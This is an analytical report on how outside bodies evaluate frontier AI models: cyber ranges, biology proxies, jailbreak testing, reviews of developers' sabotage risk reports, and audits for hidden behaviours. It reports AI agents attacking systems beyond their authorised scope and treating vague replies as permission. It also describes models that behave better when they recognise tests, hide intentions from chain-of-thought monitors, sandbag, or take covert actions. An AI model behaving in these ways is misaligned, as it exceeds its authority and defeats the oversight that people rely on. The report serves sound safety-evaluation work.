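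AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it on 28 July, but the activity had started on 25 July. AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself in real time, and its general security monitoring caught the unusual traffic. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. It has since begun to add real-time monitoring and tighter network controls, and said it intended to have METR review the incident independently. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which protects outsiders but makes the test less realistic, because a human attacker could look things up and download tools.

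Like AISI, OpenAI lost control of one of its own cyber tests that month, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

These incidents led AISI to test whether models would attack systems beyond their assigned targets. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, AISI ran a version of it, with its cyber classifiers off, in a simulation where such attacks would not affect anyone. AISI looked in particular for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the victim will later install. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When AISI rewrote the instructions to say explicitly that only the listed local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally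 attacked others. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), by contrast, describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI's and AISI's findings could both be true, because ordinary coding tasks seldom give a model a reason to attack anyone, while AISI set a hacking task and drew on past incidents to look for a particular failure. The 29.2 per cent figure also partly reflects skill, since a more capable model will finish more of the attacks it starts. Outside tests are most useful in cases like this, where the developer's average looks good but the problem appears under conditions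 that the average hardly covers.

The main weakness of AISI's result is that the model may have recognised the simulation and therefore acted less carefully than it would in actual use. AISI considers it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation. The July runs make that possibility hard to dismiss, although another developer's model took most of the actions in them.

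### Biology: testing with proxies

A cyber evaluator can build a fake network and let the model attack it. Biology has no equivalent, because a direct test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would involve making one. Even a partial attempt could be illegal and dangerous, and a detailed report on it could help someone who wants to make a weapon. Biological evaluators therefore use proxies, which are safer tasks that need some of the same knowledge or skill.

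Written tests are the cheapest to run. AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from DSIT, the government department that AISI belongs to. SecureBio, which has reviewed Anthropic's own evidence, also uses written tests. These tests can show that a model knows the relevant biology, but laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to work out why an experiment failed, often from signs that people don't know how to describe to a chatbot.

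Other proxies test what an AI agent can do at a computer. In October 2026 AISI published a study of whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools gives less protection.

The closest proxy for dangerous laboratory work is a trial in which beginners do harmless work that resembles it. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial between June and August 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models or only ordinary internet resources on a set of tasks that together model the process of producing a virus in the laboratory. People who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, so random assignment helps the trial measure uplift, the extra help that AI gives beyond what a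 beginner could find anyway.

In the AI group, 5.2 per cent of participants (about four people) completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6 per cent (about five people) in the internet group. The trial found no sign that AI helped novices to finish, but it was too small to rule out a substantial effect. By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of such a low success rate.

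Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of the individual tasks, which more people completed. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a reduction in success of about a quarter to more than a doubling. They did this analysis after seeing the main result, which is another reason to treat the estimate as only suggestive.

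DSIT says that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of their reach. This may be compatible with the trial's result, because help with one procedure may not be enough to get a beginner through a long series of steps in which any failure ends the attempt. The trial gives good reason to doubt that high scores on written tests translate directly into practical ability, but it is much weaker evidence that AI gives novices no meaningful help.

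The result also goes out of date quickly, because a laboratory trial takes months to plan, run and analyse, and developers release new models throughout. The participants used models from mid-2025, which are older than the models that completed AISI's cyber ranges. Models' biological ability may not have improved as fast as their hacking ability, but nobody can assume that it stayed the same. People are also getting better at using AI, so the same model might help a novice more in 2026 than it did a year earlier. A clear positive result would have stayed informative for longer, because newer models are seldom less capable than older ones.

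### Testing the safeguards

A capable model may still be difficult to misuse, so AISI tests safeguards separately from capability. It measures how much effort it takes to get forbidden help from a model with its safeguards on. The risk from a released model depends on both its capability and the strength of its safeguards.

Test results also depend on which safeguards are on. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to give help it was trained to refuse. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks without the classifiers and other protections that surround the released product, and says that this measures only one layer of its defences. Such a test shows how well the refusal training resists jailbreaks, but not whether an attacker would get past the whole system.

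AISI's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which get around a model's safety rules in general rather than for a single question. According to DSIT, the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied a lot between companies, as Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improing, says UK government-backed body* also reports. A few hours of expert work might deter a casual user, but probably not a determined group.

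Hours of expert work may also be a poor measure of security once attackers can automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Using such a tool takes much less skill than building it.

If testers make 1,000 independent attempts to break a safeguard and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts would expect about 30 successes. This calculation understates the risk, because real attackers' attempts aren't independent: they learn from each failure and share what works. A failed attack therefore shows mainly that this team, with these methods, could not break the safeguard in the time it had.

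CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, shows that a little more time can change an evaluation's conclusion. In 2025 CAISI's experts found two new security vulnerabilities in the product and at first thought that attackers could not use them. After further analysis, they found a way to combine the vulnerabilities with a weakness in the AI agent itself, and the resulting attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI. Under certain circumstances, it could have given an attacker remote control of the computer systems the agent was using.

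Safeguard tests can also make a system look weaker than it is. Authorised testers can spend hours trying to get past the safeguards, while a developer that notices an ordinary user doing the same may close the account. The institutes have also had inside information about the classifiers that an outside attacker would have to discover.

Most of these protections depend on the developer controlling the model, so they do little once its weights are public. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this filtering worked well on open-weight protein models and largely preserved their other abilities, but that fine-tuning might undo it.

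## Reviewing the developer's own evidence: gpt-oss and Anthropic's risk reports

Instead of testing a model themselves, external evaluators can review the developer's methods, or its whole argument about risk, without repeating the experiments.

The usual reasons for reviewing a developer's evidence instead of running new experiments are cost and scarce expertise. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that some of the company's worst-case experiments need infrastructure and skills that are rare outside the major AI companies. OpenAI thought outsiders would contribute more by improving such an experiment than by attempting their own. Repeating an experiment can also be dangerous. If the aim is to make a model as good as possible at creating biological threats, repeating the experiment produces a second dangerous model that must be guarded. And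 some claims concern the company more than the model, such as how its staff use AI in their research, so the evidence exists only in the developer's records.

A reviewer can judge whether the developer's conclusion is right, whether the argument supports it, and whether the evidence is as the developer describes it. A developer may reach the right conclusion by a bad argument, or argue well from figures that are wrong.

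### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain the model and nobody can recall it. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI therefore retrained it as a malicious user might, to see whether it would reach the "High" capability threshold in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cyber attack, OpenAI trained it on capture-the-flag challenges.

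METR (2025) was one of several outside reviewers. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of the retrained model at work. The preliminary results came from a different OpenAI model, o4-mini. METR therefore commented on the method before OpenAI had applied it to gpt-oss in its final form, while there was still time to change the method.

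OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that would improve elicitation or add a test, mattered for catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the decision to release it. OpenAI also did not ask about better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights.

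METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as highly urgent.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Further information | 3 | 1 |
| Mitigation | 1 | 0 |

METR's figures add up to eight, while OpenAI says it adopted nine. OpenAI gave METR its reasons for declining the others.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o3, an earlier model close to the High threshold, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. METR reasoned that ProtocolQA might therefore decide whether a model counted as High, and asked for extra checks on it. An earlier version of the test had overestimated models' performance, so OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. It also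 added protocols with deliberately inserted errors to the fine-tuning data to prepare the model for this kind of task. At METR's request, OpenAI published results that help readers distinguish refusals from a lack of ability.

The retrained gpt-oss still did worse than o3, according to the abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High capability level.

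METR could not find out exactly what "High" meant. It asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process" that considers test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical capability. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them. METR could therefore judge whether OpenAI had tried hard enough to make the model dangerous, but not whether the model fell below the threshold. The comparison with o3 supports OpenAI's conclusion only if OpenAI had classified o3 correctly.

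OpenAI also had to approve METR's account of the review, and it asked for one material change. METR had mentioned differences between the published paper and the earlier draft when discussing the threshold criteria. OpenAI considers unpublished drafts confidential, so METR removed the reference. METR says its conclusions stayed the same, but the deleted passage concerned the most important question the review left open.

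### The pilot review of sabotage risk

METR's gpt-oss review, published in October 2025, covered one experiment. That same month, Anthropic released a complete argument about the risk from its models, along with METR's review of it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presents the argument as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later adopt under its own safety policy. The report considers whether Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and concludes that the risk is very low but not fully negligible.

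Anthropic based this on three claims about Opus 4: it is unreliable on long, complex tasks; it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks; and it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across conversations. Anthropic then applied these claims to nine ways sabotage might happen, such as poisoning the training data of future models or planting weaknesses in code.

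According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the work began on 20 August and went through several rounds of revision. METR read the unredacted report, a draft of a critical review by an internal Anthropic team, and samples of the data from Anthropic's alignment tests. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its judgement would depend on, including that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its chain of thought.

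The most useful correction in the review came after METR asked for details about Anthropic's answer that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Such pressure could teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning, where monitors would look for them.

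METR's main remaining disagreement followed from this. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not conceal a complex plan, but METR thought some kinds of concealment might be simple. A model could learn to leave its goals unmentioned, or to recognise a test, without any written reasoning. In that case, good behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests would be weaker evidence than the company claimed.

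METR also discounted one of Anthropic's checks on those tests, in which auditors found a hidden flaw that researchers had trained into a model. METR thought the flaw was so broad and easy to trigger that finding it was weak evidence that auditors would catch a subtle one.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic fixed many of the problems. METR agreed that the risk was very low, with slightly less confidence than it would otherwise have had. It considered Opus 4 too limited for the remaining gaps to matter much.

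### Claude Opus 4.6: help from public use

That reassurance weakens as models improve. In March 2026, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had sent METR an unredacted copy and answered more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

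METR's main concern was that the alignment assessment might not have been sensitive enough to detect misbehaviour. The model might have recognised the tests, and the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew about, so METR suspected that similar behaviour remained undiscovered. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if people had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

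Those weeks of use are good evidence that the model doesn't often misbehave in obvious ways. They are weaker evidence about sabotage inside Anthropic, where the model has different opportunities and might act rarely and covertly. This evidence also came only after the release, so it could not have helped anyone decide whether the model was safe to release.

### An argument that did not support its conclusion

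METR was most critical of a chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company issued in February to cover its models as a whole. The chapter considers the danger that AI might automate research and development. Anthropic argued roughly as follows:

1. AI that automates research in fields such as AI or weapons could upset the balance of power. If the AI also had dangerous goals, people could lose control of it.
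2. Anthropic understands AI research best, so it uses automation there as an early proxy for automation in other fields.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 cannot yet do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so it is not close to fully automating AI research.
4. As long as a model cannot fully automate research, this kind of risk is low.
5. Anthropic's other models are less capable than Opus 4.6, so the risk of catastrophe from any of them is very low.

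Anthropic's automated tests provided little support for the third step because its models had already reached the top of most of them. On one internal suite, Anthropic would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher only if a model scored below 0.6, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought progress had been fairly steady, but said it had low confidence in that conclusion.

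The remaining evidence was the survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic had asked them whether better tools and scaffolding (the software around the model) could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them thought this more likely than not.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that this result was weak because the survey's scale could not show that something was very unlikely. The lowest answer that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40 per cent, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported the same result.

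Five of the 16 had initially given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR received only summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But a company that questions only the people whose answers imply more risk is likely to bias the result toward lower risk. The survey's wording may also have biased the result, because it told staff their answers would help rule a higher risk level in or out and asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, because its earlier experiments with software developers had shown how hard this is.

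METR also objected to other steps. It thought AI research was probably a good early indicator for other fields, but Anthropic had offered no explicit argument or comparison to show this.

The fourth step had a bigger gap, since research can get much faster without full automation. METR gave the example of AI that does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results while people choose the overall direction. The median respondent to Anthropic's own survey estimated that the model had doubled their productivity, which suggests that this possibility was worth taking seriously. Research at the company may not have gone twice as fast, since people may overestimate the help they get and some work can't be hurried. But an argument about full automation alone doesn't address the possibility of a large speed-up without it.

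METR concluded that the evidence in the chapter was inadequate, and that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on that evidence alone. It agreed with the conclusion because its own tests had shown the model's limits and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating any important field.

### What Anthropic changed

METR sent Anthropic two versions of this review on 27 April 2026. The original covered the chapter as it stood, and the updated version took into account corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR published both on 8 May and recommended that readers use the original.

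The expected corrections removed two issues. The significant one was that, of the five staff Anthropic had contacted again, one had never directly answered the question about replacing an entry-level researcher. Anthropic had counted this person among those who thought it unlikely, and explained to METR that the person "clearly" had a different question in mind. METR thought the accurate result was 15 people who thought it unlikely and one missing answer. The minor issue was that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, but Anthropic left out that word in its report and so slightly overstated the result.

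Anthropic's response therefore described the survey better but did not fix the survey or the argument. All of METR's objections to the answer scale, the proxy and the focus on full automation remain in the updated review. Anthropic also privately sent METR more information, including an analysis of how its staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes. METR considered this meaningful evidence that the risk was lower, but still needed outside evidence to call it very low.

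Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review. It didn't use the veto or redact anything, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which would have made a veto harder to hide. METR wants future agreements to limit the developer to redactions.

The review took about two months. During that time, Anthropic announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the chapter nor the review covered. That November, METR reviewed the same chapter of Anthropic's August report.

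### SecureBio and the biological chapter

METR did not review the chemical and biological chapters because it lacks expertise in those fields. SecureBio has piloted a similar review of Anthropic's evidence on chemical and biological risk. In this kind of review, the evaluator sees the non-public data behind the developer's decision, asks follow-up questions, and publishes its own conclusion about the risk.

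Anthropic's February report describes a trial in which participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63 per cent on average, compared with 25 per cent for those who had only the internet, although every plan contained critical failures. Anthropic did not repeat the trial with Opus 4.6, the more capable model the chapter was about. A biology reviewer can notice this gap without running any experiment, and then ask whether Anthropic's newer, automated tests fill it.

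SecureBio is well qualified to answer, but it is not a complete outsider. Anthropic consulted it about which threats to prioritise, and it created or helped develop some of the virology tests that Anthropic used. It knows the weaknesses of those tests better than most reviewers, but it may be less inclined to question whether they were the right tests.

SecureBio's standard terms give it more control over publication than METR had. Developers can identify confidential business information for redaction, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also says whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

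### What a reviewer can establish from documents

Reviewing documents works best for judging whether the argument supports the conclusion. METR could find the problem with the survey's answer scale by reading the questions, and the gap between full automation and faster research by reading the chapter, without running the model. Developers can also do the most about this kind of criticism, by designing a better survey or supplying the missing argument.

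Reviewers have more difficulty settling whether the conclusion is right, because a bad argument may still have a true conclusion. To judge this, METR had to use its own test results and the model's record in public use, as well as Anthropic's documents. A model that the developer has not released may have no public record. The reviewer can then still say that the developer hasn't made its case, but may have no basis for its own view of the risk.

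Document review can only partly establish whether the evidence is as the developer describes it. A reviewer can compare a public summary with the material behind it, as METR did when it found the missing survey answer. A reviewer can also ask precise questions that lead a developer to check its own claims, as Anthropic did with the training pressure on Opus 4. But in both cases the information came from Anthropic. During the pilot, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into its newer models. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to its checklist, to compare their accounts. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but it had interviewed only one employee by publication.

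Omissions are especially hard to find by reviewing a developer's own evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million contractor chats over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A reviewer who reads a description of such filters can assess their design and test results, but can discover that some traffic bypasses them only if the developer knows about the gap and mentions it, or if the reviewer has access to the systems.

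## What deeper access adds: experiments on finding hidden behaviour

Outside evaluators often ask for deeper access because they expect it to reveal problems they would miss through an API. Nobody can fully check this on a real frontier model, because nobody has a complete list of its problems. Researchers can instead plant a problem in a model, give people or programs different kinds of access, and see which of them find it.

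### The argument against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued for deeper access when, as far as the public knew, outsiders had tested leading models only with black-box queries and limited documentation. Some evaluators now receive helpful-only models and raw chain of thought.

The objections to black-box tests still apply. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses shape the results. They can easily miss an unusual jailbreak or a backdoor. They also can't examine parts of the system separately, for example to distinguish the effect of a filter from the behaviour of the model behind it. And a developer who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

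Casper and colleagues list the techniques that each kind of access permits. With white-box access, for example, an evaluator can use gradients to search automatically for inputs that cause harmful output. The list doesn't show how much more an evaluator would find by using these techniques.

In the same year, Cen and Alur (2024) argued in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that any audit needs at least black-box access. They said that it gives concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, and that the results are sure to match how the system would behave in practice. The two papers don't contradict each other on the need for black-box access, since it could be necessary but insufficient. But the claim that test results match real behaviour is harder to defend now that models have become better at recognising tests.

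### A hidden objective and 56 planted behaviours

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran an early experiment of this kind, which they called an auditing game, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Teams investigated a model that had a hidden objective. A team with access to the model's weights and training data uncovered it, while a team limited to API access did not, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

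This result supports the argument for deeper access but doesn't show which kind of access made the difference. The successful team could both study the model's weights with white-box tools and search its training data for anything suspicious. The two teams also had different members, so skill or luck may explain part of the result. And the result comes from a single game, with one model and one objective.

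*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from a project involving researchers at Anthropic, covers many more cases. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. For each behaviour, they trained some versions on example conversations in which the model shows it, and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe the model as having it, a method inspired by the work of Marks and colleagues. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using a weaker and a stronger form of this training, which produced 56 models in total.

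An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, it included the right answer 35.5 per cent of the time. It did best with tools that don't look inside the model at all:

- Text completion, in which the model continues a piece of raw text instead of answering as an assistant, raised the rate to 58.0 per cent.
- User sampling, in which the model writes the user's next message, raised it to 53.2 per cent.
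- Prefilling, in which the agent writes the first words of the model's reply, raised it to 51.6 per cent.

These gains appeared only when a second AI model generated many varied prompts for each technique. Without the second model, all three techniques performed about as well as ordinary chat. So the agent gained more from better use of black-box access than from deeper access.

White-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained with documents and given the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference on models trained with example conversations. One tool, which alters a model's activations to push it towards honesty, reduced the agent's overall success rate to 22.3 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes neglected a useful tool, couldn't separate the relevant evidence from noise, or saw the evidence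 but failed to form the right hypothesis.

These results weaken the case for white-box tools more than the case for deeper access in general. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a skilled human team might use the same tools better. The investigator also never had the training data, which may have been what mattered in the auditing game. Even the successful black-box techniques require the developer's cooperation if its ordinary API does not offer prefilling or raw text completion.

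The training method affected success as much as the tools did. With text completion and the helper model, the agent identified more than 80 per cent of the behaviours researchers had planted with documents. The gains were modest on models trained with examples, and largely disappeared after the stronger training against confession. An evaluator who does well on planted behaviours may therefore do much worse on one that arises by accident in ordinary training, or one that a capable model is trying to hide.

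### Trading access for queries and computing power

An evaluator who can't get deeper access might ask for more queries or use more computing power to analyse the answers. Goyal and colleagues measured how far access, the number of queries and computing power can replace each other, by varying all three together over three audit tasks.

In each task, a small neural network called a probe serves as the auditor. The researchers start with models for which they already know the right answer. They give the probe the information that a given level of access would reveal, train it on labelled examples, and score it on examples it has not seen. The number of parameters in the probe represents computing capacity. They repeat this 64 times for every combination of the three resources, with different random choices each time.

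They then draw level curves, which join the combinations of resources that give the same audit quality, like contour lines on a map. If a curve passes through both "little access, many queries" and "more access, few queries", the auditor can substitute one resource for the other, and the curve shows at what rate. If the curve runs parallel to an axis, more of the resource on that axis makes no difference.

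#### Fairness

The fairness task used 1,650 small classifiers, simple models that make yes-or-no predictions. The probe had to estimate the difference between a classifier's average prediction for one group and its average for another:

Fairness gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

Each probe received between 4 and 100 queries and their answers. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the fairness gap runs from 0 to 1. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the fairness gap is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough outputs can measure it.

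#### Manipulated answers

In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer receives a query and returns the model's answer to a different input. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers and chose the substitute input so that it reversed the answer but still looked plausible. They measured the probe's success with AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

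A probe given only the yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, however many queries or parameters it had, because the answers alone contain no sign of the substitution. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when the probe was also given the classifier's raw numerical output, and by another 0.06 with the hidden layer closest to the output. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer closest to the input added 0.05, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers discard. Once the probe had access beyond the answers, more queries helped, up to about 100 per model.

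Deeper access was therefore decisive, but the developer in this experiment cheated only by returning real activations for the wrong input. A developer willing to swap answers might also fabricate activations to match. Goyal and colleagues expect fabrication to be harder than changing a single answer, and say that catching it would require a more sophisticated probe and consistency checks over many samples.

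#### Lies

The third task used four open-weight language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. Users asked them whether simple statements were true, and some conversations included a hidden instruction to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction, and had to classify whether the reply was a lie. The table gives the largest probe's average score across the four models.

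| What the probe sees | Trained on 100 transcripts | Trained on 3,000 transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and a summary of log-probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same plus one hidden layer near the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same plus five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

On average, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer were slightly more useful than 3,000 transcripts without it, but the difference varied greatly between models. Matching 100 transcripts with a hidden layer took about 1,000 transcripts with log-probabilities for Mistral and about 3,000 for Gemma. For Llama and Qwen, even 3,000 were not enough. A regulator who worked out how much access was needed for one model could therefore get it wrong for the next.

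The other layers added little, and so did more computing power. A probe 25 times larger improved the average score by at most 0.035. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that, for this task, a developer could show the auditor one layer and keep the rest private without weakening the audit much.

These scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. The researchers then tested the same probes on other kinds of lie. In one, a user states a harmful purpose and the model falsely denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question. In another, the model deliberately picks a wrong answer to such a question. In a third, it misdescribes its own character. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On deliberately wrong answers, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing.

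Greater access sometimes made probes worse at detecting unfamiliar lies. Scores on the deliberately wrong answers peaked when the probe had access to log-probabilities and fell when it had access to hidden layers, though more access helped with some other lies. For probes with access to hidden layers, training on more transcripts also lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies. Goyal and colleagues suggest that these probes learned features specific to the lies they were trained on, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive.

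The scores on unfamiliar lies are more relevant to auditing a frontier model than the near-perfect ones. Auditors seldom have thousands of labelled examples of the deception they are looking for, and if they did, they would already know about the problem. The fairness and manipulation results come from tiny classifiers with five inputs each, so the exact numbers probably won't carry over to large systems. The experiment also leaves out training data, retraining the model and internal documents, and the probes' questions could not depend on earlier answers.

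Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should specify access, data and computing power together, based on the audit's purpose. This is more useful than a general demand for white-box access. An auditor checking for discrimination may do better to negotiate for more queries than for white-box access, but no number of queries would have exposed the swapped answers.

### When the model recognises the test

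Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is another reason for deeper access. It weakens tests of propensity most directly, because the model may behave better than it does with real users. It also weakens tests of capability if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the cases it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies four out of five evaluation cases as tests, the evaluator will see misbehaviour in only 2 per cent of cases. More tests of the same kind would measure that 2 per cent more precisely, but would not bring the estimate closer to 10 per cent.

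Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment, from a joint project with OpenAI, that tested whether a model's awareness of being evaluated changes its behaviour. Researchers edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3. When they removed reasoning about being in an evaluation, the rate at which the model took covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. The starting rates differ, so the sizes of the two changes aren't directly comparable, but both results suggest that awareness of being evaluated reduces covert actions. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. An evaluator with ordinary API access could not have made these edits.

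Models that suspect they are being tested don't always write it down. Anthropic found written signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview 0.8 per cent of the time. By examining activations, it found unwritten signs 6.5 per cent of the time. Using another method, which translates activations into ordinary language, it found signs of awareness 16 per cent of the time where the model had written nothing about it. An evaluator who read only the chain of thought would have missed most of these cases.

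The figures for unwritten awareness are less certain than they look, because nobody can independently check what the model recognised. Anthropic built some of its probes by contrasting sets of prompts, and these probes may respond to other differences between the sets. The lie-detection results also call for caution, because those probes were nearly perfect on familiar examples but much worse on new ones.

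Researchers can avoid part of this problem by steering, which means changing the model's activations and watching what it does. Anthropic suppressed internal patterns associated with evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found that some forms of misaligned behaviour became more common. This test doesn't depend on counting how often the model was suspicious. But steering can affect more than the patterns it targets, so some of the extra misbehaviour might be a side effect.

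### Apollo's case for white-box access

Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that governments and outside evaluators may soon be unable to verify claims about loss of control without deeper access. It made three recommendations:

- Outside evaluators should receive, at minimum, raw chain of thought, the ability to fine-tune, versions of the model with reduced safeguards, relevant tools, and activations.
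- If a developer steers its model to reduce evaluation awareness in its own tests, it should offer outsiders a version of the model with equivalent steering.
- Outsiders should get the same kinds of access as the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well.

Apollo wrote the piece with AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing. Apollo tests models for deception, so it would benefit directly from the access it proposes. The examples in the piece are mostly experiments run by developers or with a developer's help. They show that the methods can produce useful evidence, but not that outsiders with a week or two would use them equally well.

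Apollo also argues that evaluators should assume that models are always aware of being tested and that this awareness materially affects any black-box result. This goes further than its evidence, because measured rates of awareness vary a lot with the method, and success at a dangerous task still counts if the model noticed the test. A low rate of misbehaviour is much weaker evidence, so the assumption is sensible for claims that rely on one.

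The proposal for equal access is the easiest to defend, because it doesn't depend on white-box tools being better in general. If a developer supports a safety claim with a steering experiment, an outsider who can't run that experiment can't properly check the claim. But a developer could meet the standard simply by running fewer such experiments itself.

### The security costs

Developers have reasons to refuse deeper access. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without safeguards. Details of the training method or architecture are trade secrets that could help a competitor build a similar model. Training data may include personal information. The developer's staff also have to set up and supervise the access.

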